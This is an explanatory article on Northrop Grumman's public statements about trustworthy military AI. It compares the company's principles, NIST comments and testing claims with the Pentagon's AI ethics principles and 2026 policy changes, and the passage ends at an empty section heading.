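# Northrop Grumman's public statements on trusted and responsible AI

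## The company, its main customer and the Pentagon's AI principles

Northrop Grumman, an American aerospace and defense company based in Falls Church, Virginia, builds military aircraft, missiles, radars and satellites. Since about 2021 it has published statements on how it makes artificial intelligence (AI) for military use trustworthy. Much of the vocabulary in these statements comes from the company's main customer, the US Department of Defense (DoD), which adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In 2026 the department changed much of what it wants from AI suppliers.

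Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" (DoW) as a secondary title under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Northrop Grumman's latest annual filing uses the new name.

### What the company sells, and to whom

Northrop Grumman's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report required by US securities law, lists four business sectors. Aeronautics Systems builds the B-21 Raider bomber and large uncrewed surveillance aircraft such as the Triton. Defense Systems is developing the Sentinel intercontinental missile and makes the Integrated Battle Command System, which links sensors and weapons for the US Army and Poland. Mission Systems makes radars, targeting pods and electronic warfare equipment, and Space Systems makes satellites, interceptors and rocket motors.

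The US government accounted for 84 percent of the company's $41.95 billion in sales in 2025, or roughly $35 billion. The share was 87 percent in 2024 and 86 percent in 2023. Some of that money comes from civilian agencies such as NASA, but the company names DoD and the intelligence agencies as its principal customers. The company therefore has little reason to write AI principles that differ from DoD's.

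Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about the company's work. Northrop Grumman estimates that restricted programs make up about 45 percent of the business in Space Systems, 40 percent in Aeronautics Systems, 30 percent in Mission Systems and under 5 percent in Defense Systems. The public cannot see how the company tested any AI those programs contain.

Northrop Grumman is also a defense prime, meaning a company that contracts directly with a government for major military systems and manages the subcontractors. It names Boeing, General Dynamics, L3Harris, Lockheed Martin and RTX as competitors, along with a growing number of startups. These firms often work as subcontractors for one another, so a prime may have to vouch for AI components it did not build.

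### The five principles, one by one

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, first proposed the principles in October 2019. Over twelve months, the Board held two public listening sessions, ran two practical exercises with DoD leaders and staff, and interviewed dozens of lawyers, ethicists, engineers and officials. *AI Principles*, the Board's supporting document for the proposal, contains the original wording and the reasons for it. Four months after the proposal, the Department of Defense adopted all five principles for combat and non-combat uses, but edited each one. The department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* contains the final text.

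*Responsible* means that DoD personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The Board had proposed "human beings" instead of "DoD personnel", and had also made them responsible for the outcomes of AI systems. The Board's wording would have covered Northrop Grumman's engineers, but the adopted wording puts no duty on them because they are not DoD personnel. The Board also urged vendors, contractors and program managers to communicate early and clearly about responsibility, because people tend to trace it only after something has gone wrong. It warned that indemnification, where the government covers a supplier against claims from third parties, may encourage some contractors to take more risks in development.

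The *equitable* principle commits the department to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The Board avoided the more common word "fair" because the department does not want its fights to be fair. It expected the principle to apply more to office uses than to combat, and gave the example of software that helps select service members for promotion and learns from biased records of past promotions. The Board's draft had called for steps to *avoid* bias that would inadvertently harm people. The department weakened "avoid" to "minimize", but it also cut the reference to harm, which widened the principle to any unintended bias.

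Under the *traceable* principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The Board referred to "technical experts", a narrower group than the department's "relevant personnel". Of the five principles, this one probably depends most on suppliers, because the company that trains a model usually holds the training records.

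The department calls an AI capability *reliable* if it has "explicit, well-defined uses" and is tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. The limit to defined uses is important because a program's success at recognizing vehicles in desert images doesn't show how well it will perform over a harbor. The Board had asked for robustness, meaning performance that holds up when conditions change, but the department replaced this with effectiveness.

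The last principle, *governable*, covers what happens when a system misbehaves. Engineers should design it to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and someone must be able to disengage or deactivate it. The Board's version mentioned "human or automated" shutdown and singled out escalatory behavior, but the adopted text dropped both phrases. The Board feared that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than commanders could find a way to de-escalate, and it cited the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices hit a preset threshold.

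All five principles are policy rather than law. They set no error rates, thresholds or test procedures, so a company can declare its alignment with all five without committing to any numerical standard. The Board expected some principles to override others depending on the context.

### "Justified confidence" and the 2022 Pathway

Northrop Grumman's favored phrase for its goal, "justified confidence", comes from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and national security. In *Northrop Grumman Building ‘Justified Confidence’ for Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an announcement reprinted by the trade magazine Pipeline, the company takes the term to mean AI systems that are "robust, reliable and accountable", with attributes that can be verified and validated. Verification checks a system against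 its specification, while validation checks whether it does the job its users need.

The Commission, as the company quotes it, argued for this on practical grounds. If AI systems are unpredictable or do not work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them, Congress will not pay for them and the public will not support them. That reasoning suits a supplier well, since it makes trust a condition of sales. It also requires the supplier to provide evidence, because confidence is not justified without it.

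In June 2022 DoD published its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for putting the five principles into practice. The Department of the Air Force summarizes it as covering governance, workforce development, management of AI over its life cycle, and collaboration. These were tasks for the department, and they reached contractors indirectly, through what the department would ask for when it bought AI. In the magazine article *Delivering the Promise of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Hahn, Muller and two other Northrop Grumman employees called the Pathway "required reading" for defense companies because it pointed toward responsible AI as a part of acquisition. They cited no contract clause that already required it.

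### Where the principles stand in 2026

No public order withdrawing the five principles has come to light. In September 2025 the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) still presented them as the department's commitment on its web page *Responsible AI*, and the Air Force still listed the Pathway in March 2026. The department's 2020 article on the principles now carries a banner marking it as part of a "historical collection", but this probably doesn't mean the principles have been retired. The same banner appears on the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described that directive as current policy in March 2026.

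But the principles are no longer the department's main reference point. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy, a memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. One passage redefines "Responsible AI" without mentioning the five principles. Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and called for models free of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He also required all existing AI guidance to conform to the memo. In a speech three days later, which LexBlog quotes, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" and within the law.

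In the strategy, Hegseth's list of "blockers" to remove covers data sharing, security authorizations, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation, which the *reliable* principle depends on. This is a little narrower than the reading in Defense One (2026), which was that the strategy treats responsible AI itself as a blocker. Hegseth also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". For a contractor that advertises careful testing, this changes what the customer rewards.

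President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 pulls partly the other way. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he orders "rigorous" testing and evaluation and requires that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The five principles go unnamed here as well, though some of their content returns:

- Reliability keeps its name, and robustness, which DoD had edited out in 2020, comes back.
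- Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, is close to *governable*.
- Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use, which overlaps with *responsible*.
- A ban on embedding "ideological bias" stands where *equitable* stood, and the two have little in common. A skewed promotion model could be free of ideology and still treat people unfairly.
- *Traceable* has no clear counterpart.

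Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with its "associated guidance". DoD adopted its principles more than four years before that policy, so the rescission does not clearly apply to them. But agencies must align all their relevant policies with the new memorandum, and DoD could still change or drop the principles when it does so.

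DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, is already under revision. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the Board borrowed for its first principle. The department last updated the directive in January 2023. Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by early September 2026. The new version was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

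### What changed for suppliers

The new contract terms affect companies more directly than the principles did, but it is less clear how far they apply to a business like Northrop Grumman's. The "any lawful use" clause covers purchases of AI services, and Hegseth's memo does not define "AI services", so a radar containing a trained model may or may not count. The department had not released the clause when LexBlog described the plan.

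Other demands plainly apply to the primes. Program managers buying AI must insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for a third party to add components "without prime contractor support". That weakens a prime's hold on its own systems. Under NSPM-11, agencies must also ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on. An off switch controlled by the operator fits both this rule and the *governable* principle, but a switch that the supplier could use on its own would break the rule.

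Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. This also applies to subcontractors. Waivers last a year at most. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the memorandum's main policies will become contract requirements.

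A prime contractor also has to watch whose AI models it uses. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic lost a court challenge to the Pentagon's designation of it as a "supply-chain risk", a label that usually goes to firms with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Lawyers writing in Law360 advised other contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

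On October 20, 2026, the department's head of contracting policy sent out the most detailed paperwork so far, a set of templates for buying large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the templates include standard wording on the documents that vendors must supply to show that a model is truthful and ideologically neutral. The department accepts that a contractor further from the original developer will have less information to give. This is a form of traceability with a much narrower purpose, and it doesn't cover systems that recognize targets or steer aircraft unless they include a language model.

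### The company's main statements

Northrop Grumman has set out its position on its website, in comments to a standards body and in the texts listed here. Its annual filing carries more weight than the announcement and the magazine article, because the company answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission for the filing's accuracy, while the other two are closer to publicity. The announcement and the article also share whole sentences, so they count as one account.

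| Date | Statement | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 or later | Announcement on "justified confidence", which Pipeline reprinted | Company publicity in a trade magazine |
| Fall 2022 | Article by Hahn and colleagues in *Ethisphere Magazine* | Magazine article by company staff |
| January 2026 | Form 10-K for 2025, from Northrop Grumman | Securities filing |

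## What the company says its AI must be

Northrop Grumman's main list of AI principles is on its web page *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, which survives in at least three archived versions. In the older wording, the company takes its principles from the Defense Innovation Board and DoD, and promises that its AI "will be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable, and auditable and protected against threats". The two bodies define *responsible* differently, and only the Board's definition would have covered the company's engineers. A reader can't tell from the page which definition the company accepts.

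By April 2025, Northrop Grumman had added an opening sentence about a responsible approach to "developing, procuring, and deploying" AI. The older opening mentioned only development. The wider wording suits a prime contractor, which buys many components from other firms. The principles that followed were still those of the Board and DoD.

A copy stored on February 22, 2026 lists five principles of the company's own: human-centered, secure, accountable, robust and ethical. The company still claims alignment with DoD's principles, but it now writes that its AI technologies *are* responsible, equitable and so on, instead of that they *will be*. This changes a promise into a claim about existing products, and that claim needs evidence.

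The February copy of the page was stored six weeks after Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy came out. That date shows only that the text existed by then, so the company may have rewritten the page well before the strategy. It may also have changed the page again since February.

### What the new list adds and drops

Northrop Grumman added "auditable" and "protected against threats" to DoD's five words. In a separate article on AI ethics, the company presents both as necessary to "operationalize" the Board's principles. DoD's *traceable* principle already includes auditable methods, and *reliable* already includes security. Naming threats separately still adds something, because DoD promises to test security within a system's defined uses, and an enemy who feeds a sensor false signals will not respect those limits. "Auditable" adds less, since the company doesn't name an auditor.

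The 2026 list does not match DoD's one to one. The pairings in this table go by meaning.

| DoD principle | Closest company principle in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Accountable | DoD's text covers only its own personnel, while "accountable" can also cover the company |
| Equitable | Ethical | Equity loses its own heading, though bias remains a subject |
| Traceable | Accountable, in part | No heading for knowing how a system was built or where its data came from |
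| Reliable | Robust | Gains performance under changed conditions, but the heading leaves out DoD's limit to defined uses |
| Governable | Human-centered | Puts human oversight first, while DoD also wants systems that can detect unintended consequences |
| None | Secure | Turns "protected against threats" into a principle of its own |

Traceability is probably the most important omission, since it is the DoD principle that depends most on suppliers. "Accountable" partly overlaps with it, but a company can accept blame for a failure without being able to reconstruct what caused it. Northrop Grumman still claims alignment with all five DoD principles, so it hasn't rejected traceability.

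The change to *equitable* is smaller than it looks, because DoD's adopted text mentions only unintended bias, and a principle that addresses bias can keep most of that meaning. But the headings no longer convey the idea of a fair result. Engineers can reduce bias in data or a model and still leave people treated unfairly. The word "bias" is also closer to the customer's current language, since Trump's June 2026 memorandum bans "ideological bias", though the company's wording came first.

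### Human control, in the company's words and in DoD's

The company also promises "meaningful human oversight and control" on the February 2026 page. The comparable Department of Defense standard is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The company's phrase is broader than DoD's directive, which applies to weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and mines, among other things. An unarmed surveillance drone, for example, falls outside the directive but would fall under a company principle that covers AI in general.

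"Control" also appears to require more than "judgment". Suppose a commander chooses the area, the time and the type of target, and launches a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself. The commander has exercised judgment, but may have no control after the launch. DoD's policy allows for such a weapon. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack.

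Northrop Grumman has gone further than DoD at least once. In a sponsored post on Breaking Defense (2021), Amanda Muller, then the company's Responsible AI Lead, said that the human "always maintains the ability to govern that AI algorithm". Taken literally, this would rule out a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, even if DoD had approved it. But the post is advertising, and the company promises less in its more formal documents.

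Nobody has settled what "meaningful" requires in the company's phrase. Tan objects that neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate levels of human judgment" has an agreed definition. In 2016 the US government defended its vague wording by arguing that the right amount of human judgment depends on the setting. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a building to strike may have days. Human Rights Watch (2023) still criticized DoD for not clarifying the wording when it revised the directive.

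DoD does surround its vague phrase with requirements that an inspector could check:

- An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input.
- Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding.

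Systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the deputy secretary may waive it in cases of "urgent military need". Even with these exceptions, DoD's standard is easier to enforce than the company's, though it sounds weaker. The directive also requires DoD to follow its five principles when it uses AI in weapons, and requires two offices to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements".

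It is uncertain how long these rules will last. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the Washington Post, the 2023 text was still the latest public version in late September 2026, three weeks after Trump's deadline for an update. The same report describes UN talks in Geneva earlier that month, where American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards from a draft text on autonomous weapons. These included requirements that people review targets picked by an AI system and that systems work predictably and reliably. The 2023 directive has similar provisions.

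A Senate defense bill would define "appropriate levels of human judgment," but its path through Congress is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon loosens its standard, Northrop Grumman's promise of "meaningful" control could become the stricter of the two, and the company would have to decide whether to keep that promise.

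### Two letters on what the words mean

Two letters from 2022 show how the company interprets words like these. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI. Northrop Grumman's Responsible AI Working Group reviewed the drafts, and Muller signed the letters containing its comments. They are more informative than the web page because the company argues over individual words and gives its reasons.

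**Bias.** NIST had written that "absence of harmful bias is a necessary condition for fairness". In its April letter, Northrop Grumman (2022) asked NIST to replace "absence" with "mitigation". The company argued that historical data sets sometimes contain harmful bias, and that throwing them out may do more damage than keeping them and correcting for the bias. This is sensible, because a system that predicts equipment failures, for example, may have only old, uneven maintenance records to learn from.

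NIST's sentence was about fairness, and developers can keep a biased data set while still aiming for a product without harmful bias. The company's own explanation ends with ensuring fairness "in the end product", which is a more demanding goal than "mitigation", the word it requested. Any reduction in bias counts as mitigation. If a model wrongly flags one group ten times as often as another, engineers who reduce that to eight times have mitigated the bias. Even DoD's "minimize" is stricter, since it implies reducing bias as far as is practicable. The company could reasonably reply that nobody can prove a complete absence of bias, but a stated limit on the remaining bias would meet that concern better than "mitigation" does.

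**Stakeholders.** According to the NIST draft, all stakeholder groups would "ideally" be involved or represented in managing risk, including people the AI might affect. Northrop Grumman wanted the wording changed to "all affected stakeholder groups". It said that most of its AI systems "will never interact with the general public" and that the public would therefore not be a stakeholder.

The reason doesn't fit the request, because people can be affected by a system without interacting with it. A villager whose truck a targeting system mistakes for a missile launcher never uses the software, but has more at stake than its operator. The plain meaning of "affected stakeholder groups" would include that villager, but the company's explanation would leave him out. Northrop Grumman's *Human Rights Policy* similarly lists the communities where the company operates among its stakeholders, but not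 the communities where customers use its weapons. Some lawmakers do raise the interests of these people. In June 2026, Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking Hegseth what protects civilians in host countries from American autonomous weapons.

The company would have had a better argument if it had cited secrecy, since it can't invite members of the public to review a classified radar. But NIST's draft allowed people to be "represented" as well as involved, so a specialist in civilian harm with a security clearance could represent the public.

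**Reliability.** NIST's draft described a reliable model as one that "consistently generates the same results, within the bounds of acceptable statistical error". Northrop Grumman objected that a model given new data would not produce exactly the same result. It asked for wording that allows for the "non-deterministic nature" of AI systems.

This confuses two kinds of variation. A non-deterministic system can give different answers to the *same* input, for instance because it includes a random step. Any useful system, even a deterministic one, should give different answers to different inputs. The company's example is about new data, so it doesn't show that AI is non-deterministic. NIST's sentence also already allowed for some variation. If a detector finds 95 percent of vehicles on average, chance alone will typically move the count in a set of 100 by about two, so finding 95 in one set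 and 93 in the next is no sign of unreliability.

The company was still right that "the same results" is a poor test, because a model that misses the same tank every time would pass it. The test should be whether performance stays above a required level, and a definition that only allows for variation would not set one. In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Under this definition, results can vary, but a system can still fail. The requirement and the conditions must be set elsewhere, usually in the contract.

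**Teammates.** Muller (2022), by then Chief, Responsible Technology, commented on the next draft in September 2022. She objected to a passage that described the human only as a decision-maker who receives suggestions from AI, and wanted it to include human-AI teaming, as described in a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She added that the passage didn't match the draft's own appendix on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

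The request could lead to better designs. A person who only accepts or rejects suggestions may have little idea how the machine arrived at them. A pilot working with an uncrewed aircraft might also set its goals, watch for mistakes and take over parts of the task, and each of these jobs needs its own controls and training. But calling AI a teammate can blur who is responsible, because human teammates share blame and a commander can't discipline software. NIST's narrower description at least identified the person who decides. Tan sees a related problem in Directive 3000.09, where it is unclear how DoD's categories apply to AI "teammates" that propose courses of action to commanders. Teaming is compatible with "meaningful human oversight and control" if designers specify which decisions stay with a person, but the letter contains no request for NIST to require this.

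The company also asked for changes that would tighten or extend the framework. In April it pointed out that NIST had defined accuracy on the assumption that the training data was correct, and asked for a warning about biased data there too. It also wanted a broader definition of AI, borrowed from two Brookings Institution writers, because it thought NIST's covered only machine learning. A broader definition would bring more systems under the framework. It also fits the company's claim on its website that it has used AI for more than 40 years, which would be hard to defend if AI meant only recent machine learning.

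Muller wrote in September that she was pleased to see earlier comments addressed, and singled out the attention to AI's benefits and to context. Neither was among the April requests about wording, so her letter doesn't show which of those requests NIST accepted.

### Weapons the company refuses, and AI it does not

Northrop Grumman is much more definite about which weapons it won't make. Its *2022 Human Rights Report* states that the company does not make or sell cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, biological or chemical weapons, or white phosphorus weapons. It also refuses to make components for them. The report uses international conventions to define all of these except white phosphorus weapons. The company had also announced that it would give up its role as prime contractor for depleted uranium ammunition.

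The next section on the same page, about responsible AI, commits the company to developing AI ethically and securely and delivering it in a "safe, effective and ethical way." These promises cover how the company will build AI, but it does not name any AI system it would refuse to build or any use it would refuse to support.

The weapons refusals seem to be settled policy, since the *Human Rights Policy* on the company's website repeats all four. That policy has no passage on AI. A preview version of Northrop Grumman's reports page, saved in May 2026, lists the policy but no Human Rights Report, and no later edition of the report has been found. The report's AI passage may therefore be out of date.

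Chief executive Kathy Warden told investors on a year-end earnings call that Northrop Grumman would soon stop work on a program related to cluster munitions, partly out of concern for human rights, according to Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Exiting Cluster Bomb-Related Work As Warden Touts Sustainability*. The United States has not joined the treaties banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, so the company's rule on these weapons is stricter than that of the US government, its main customer.

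A fair explanation for the difference is that a treaty defines cluster munitions, so a manufacturer can tell whether it is making them, while no treaty defines a forbidden kind of military AI. Governments still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Banning the technology would also make little sense, because the same image-recognition software might guide a missile or help a rescue team find survivors.

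The white phosphorus refusal weakens this explanation, because the company adopted it without citing any treaty definition. It could write a similar rule for AI, such as refusing to build weapons that select and attack people without an operator's approval. In the report, the company does promise in general terms to decline business with unacceptable risks, even when that business is legal. That promise could cover an AI weapon, but the company decides case by case what is unacceptable, and outsiders would rarely learn of a contract it turned down.

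Ruling out a specific use or weapon would carry more commercial risk now than in 2022, because DoD wants AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". But that demand concerns restrictions on AI that the department buys. A company that declines to build a particular weapon is not restricting a product it has sold.

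## How the company says it builds and checks AI systems

Northrop Grumman's staff have described most of the steps in building an AI system, but never all in one document. The broadest account is the company's announcement on "justified confidence", which Pipeline published as *Northrop Grumman Present an Approach for Secure and Ethical AI*. Defense Advancement's *Northrop Grumman AI Development Aligns with U.S. DoD Ethics Principles*, published on July 15, 2021, repeats most of the wording, so the announcement is at least that old. Robinson, in *AI Ethics*, interviewed three of the company's experts for its website, and McKinney, in *Defense AI Technology*, spoke to AI staff for another page on the site. The magazine article by Hahn and colleagues has the most information on data. All four accounts come from the company, so they show what it intends to do, not what it did on any particular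 program.

To illustrate the steps, suppose the company is building software that finds military vehicles in images from a surveillance drone.

### Defining the use and collecting the data

The company first decides what the software is for. In the announcement, it promises that its AI will operate in "explicit, well-defined cases", which is close to DoD's wording for *reliable*. Shivani Desai, an AI systems architect, told McKinney that the company starts by asking why the customer needs AI and what the consequences of a mistake would be. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, recommends a similar start. In *It’s both AI technology and ethics that will enable JADC2*, a Breaking Defense post that Northrop Grumman sponsored in December 2021, one of the unit's technical directors explained that its guidelines are meant to clarify end goals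 and acknowledge risks early.

The vehicle finder may do little harm by overlooking a truck in a routine survey, but it could get passengers killed by mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. The harm from each kind of mistake should determine how often the customer will tolerate it. None of the four accounts links harm to error rates in this way or gives an example of an acceptable rate.

The next step is to collect data, which is harder for military systems than for most commercial ones. Desai said that defense projects rarely have balanced data sets. Hahn and colleagues write that the battlefield events of most interest are likely to be rare because an enemy tries to hide them. They suggest filling the gaps with simulated and synthetic data. Such data can help with training but is less reliable for testing, since software that finds simulated launchers may still miss real ones under camouflage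 nets.

To serve the *traceable* principle, the company says it has built tools that keep an "immutable log of data provenance", a permanent record of where data came from and how people changed it. The announcement doesn't explain how the log works. One common method is to store, with each entry, a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone later alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which reveals the change. This protects the history of the data but not its accuracy, so if an analyst labels a tractor as a tank, the log will preserve the mistake.

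Jackson Bursch, an AI software engineer, told McKinney that before deployment the company also documents where it will get information and confirms that it has permission to use that information. Robinson writes that DoD customers will have "auditable evidence" about AI models. This does not make clear whether anyone other than the customer and the company audits that evidence.

### Testing for bias and attack

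For the *equitable* principle, the company relies on a diverse engineering team and on tests for data bias that follow "commercial best practices", which it doesn't identify. A diverse team may notice gaps that a uniform one would miss, but bias still has to be measured. In the vehicle finder, the most important bias would probably concern places and equipment. For example, if nine in ten training images show desert, the software may do badly in a forest. Hahn and colleagues rightly accept that every data set is prone to bias, but they set no limit on how much may remain.

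The accounts contain little about training. The company says it is extending its DevSecOps process, which combines development, security and operation in a continuous and largely automated way, to document good practice from development to monitoring. Robinson says developers added security to the process once they learned that they couldn't add it at the end, and that experts now want to build in AI ethics the same way. Automation works well for repeating a test after every change, but people still have to decide which tests to run and what counts as a pass.

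Security is also part of DoD's *reliable* principle. Hahn and colleagues warn that adversaries may plant misinformation in data sets before training. Vern Boyle, a vice president whom Robinson interviewed, says hostile actors may use their own AI tools against a system after its release. An enemy trying to defeat the vehicle finder might circulate mislabeled photographs, hoping they end up in the training data, or paint a launcher's roof so that the software identifies the launcher as a bus.

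The company treats robustness to such attacks as crucial but gives no results. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a system's weaknesses would help an enemy. Disclosing whether people outside the development team carry out the attacks would be much less risky.

### Who can stop a release

Desai told McKinney that every algorithm goes through "rigorous verification and validation", and that if there is a chance of unintended consequences, "it will never make it out the door". Taken literally, this standard would prevent any release, because no test can rule out every unintended consequence. A workable rule would specify how likely and how serious a consequence must be to block a release, and who has the authority to block it. The four accounts include neither of these details. DoD's policy on autonomous weapons does identify the senior officials who must approve most of them.

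Robinson's article, which is undated but was online by April 2025, partly explains the missing thresholds. The standard that a model had to meet was apparently still unsettled at the time. The company was working with government organizations on policies for which tests developers must complete and document before a model is considered safe, secure and ethical enough for DoD.

### Why retraining calls for retesting

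Hahn and colleagues want developers to monitor systems after release for drift, a gradual change in the data that a system encounters. For example, if an army repaints its trucks, old training images become less useful. Justin Vivirito, the company's AI partnerships lead, told McKinney that the company works with customers' legal and policy experts to keep systems traceable, reliable and unbiased "throughout their mission life". This fits DoD's requirement to test a system for as long as it is in service. It is unclear how often the company checks its systems, or whether it can see how its software performs once a military unit uses it on a classified network.

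Engineers may respond to drift by retraining the system, but retraining can cause new problems. Bruce Swett, the company's chief AI architect, told Robinson that AI "must be continually retested" because developers keep modifying it. Retraining an image-recognition system adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an image. The system uses the same weights to recognize many kinds of objects, so a change that makes it better at recognizing one kind can make it worse at recognizing another. New data can also introduce new bias or new ways to attack the system. Robinson describes retraining on "test images", but engineers have to keep training and test images apart, because a system can do well on images it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

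In this hypothetical example, engineers check the vehicle finder on the same 1,000 test images before and after retraining:

| Test images | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 950 of common objects | 893 (94 percent) | 931 (98 percent) |
| 50 of rare objects | 45 (90 percent) | 35 (70 percent) |
| All 1,000 | 938 (93.8 percent) | 966 (96.6 percent) |

Overall accuracy rises, but the software now misses 15 rare objects instead of 5. Common objects make up 95 percent of the test set, so the 38 extra correct answers there outweigh the 10 lost among the rare ones. The new version would pass a release rule based only on overall accuracy but fail one that required at least 85 percent accuracy on each group. A commander worried about a rare missile launcher would want the per-group rule.

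Fifty images also give only a rough estimate. With 35 correct out of 50, the true accuracy on rare objects could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 81 percent. Hahn and colleagues recommend recording how changes in data affect a model's performance. That record would reveal the drop if it listed results for rare objects separately.

Some of the company's systems may change more often than this. Northrop Grumman's *Autonomy*, a web page known from a May 2026 preview version, describes systems that "continue to learn and adapt from human feedback". If they learn while in service, each change calls for a new test by Swett's reasoning. The page doesn't mention such tests. If engineers instead collect the feedback and retrain the systems later, they can test each new version before release.

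### How much a clean test proves

Even a system that passes every trial may have a significant failure rate. Suppose the vehicle finder makes no errors in 300 trials. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, so testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of error-free trials, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials.

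This works only if the trials are independent and representative. Three hundred frames from one flight over one road are not independent, because whatever helps the software with one frame also helps with the next. Trials in clear weather do not show how the system performs in fog, and enemies will look for the conditions in which it fails. An outsider can therefore learn little from a claim of "rigorous" testing without knowing the number of trials, the conditions and the failures.

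### Graceful termination

To meet the *governable* principle, the company uses graceful termination, which means safely shutting down or disengaging an AI function if the system misbehaves in use. In the December 2021 post, Amanda Muller told Breaking Defense that the operator can then take control or correct the system, for instance by changing its inputs or its algorithm. The vehicle finder is easy to disengage because an analyst can go back to examining the images by eye. An aircraft in flight needs a safe fallback, such as circling or returning to base. Adjusting an algorithm also changes the system, which by Swett's reasoning then needs another test.

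The post opens with the question of how an operator knows that the AI is wrong, and offers governability as the answer. But being able to switch a system off doesn't help an operator know when to do it. If the vehicle finder overlooks a launcher, nothing appears on the screen, so the operator would need a separate warning, such as a conflicting report from another sensor. The post mentions that people can understand and interpret what the AI is doing, but it doesn't explain how they would do so in time. If jamming cuts the connection, the operator can't intervene, and the system must detect its own misbehavior.

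### The people and partners

The company says it ensures "appropriate use of judgment and care" through employee training and DevSecOps. Under DoD's adopted principles, only DoD personnel have that duty, so the company extends it to its own engineers. Hahn and colleagues mention formal courses, mentoring and apprenticeships, and want engineers to understand the mission as well as the technology. They also describe a Chief Data Office, which sets the company's data strategy and is responsible for data quality and security.

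Muller has been the most visible person in this work. She joined Northrop Grumman in 2006 as a systems engineer and had become Chief, Responsible Technology by 2022. GovConWire, a news site on government contracting, reported from her LinkedIn profile that a promotion put her in charge of shaping processes, tools and policies for AI governance across the company. None of the four accounts describes her as having a veto over products. It is uncertain whether the post still exists.

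None of the four accounts mentions the Responsible AI Working Group, which reviewed NIST's drafts in 2022. The group may also review the company's own products, but its letters to NIST aren't evidence that it does.

The 2021 announcement names two outside partners. Credo AI, a Silicon Valley startup, shares governance tools that help the company apply its AI policies during development. Such tools can help show whether a team followed a policy, but a team that follows a lax policy can still build a poor product. Carnegie Mellon University was working with the company on best practices for secure and ethical AI. A year later, Hahn and colleagues still named Credo AI but referred only to "top universities". Neither text identifies a finding or a tested product from these partnerships.

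### What the company tells investors

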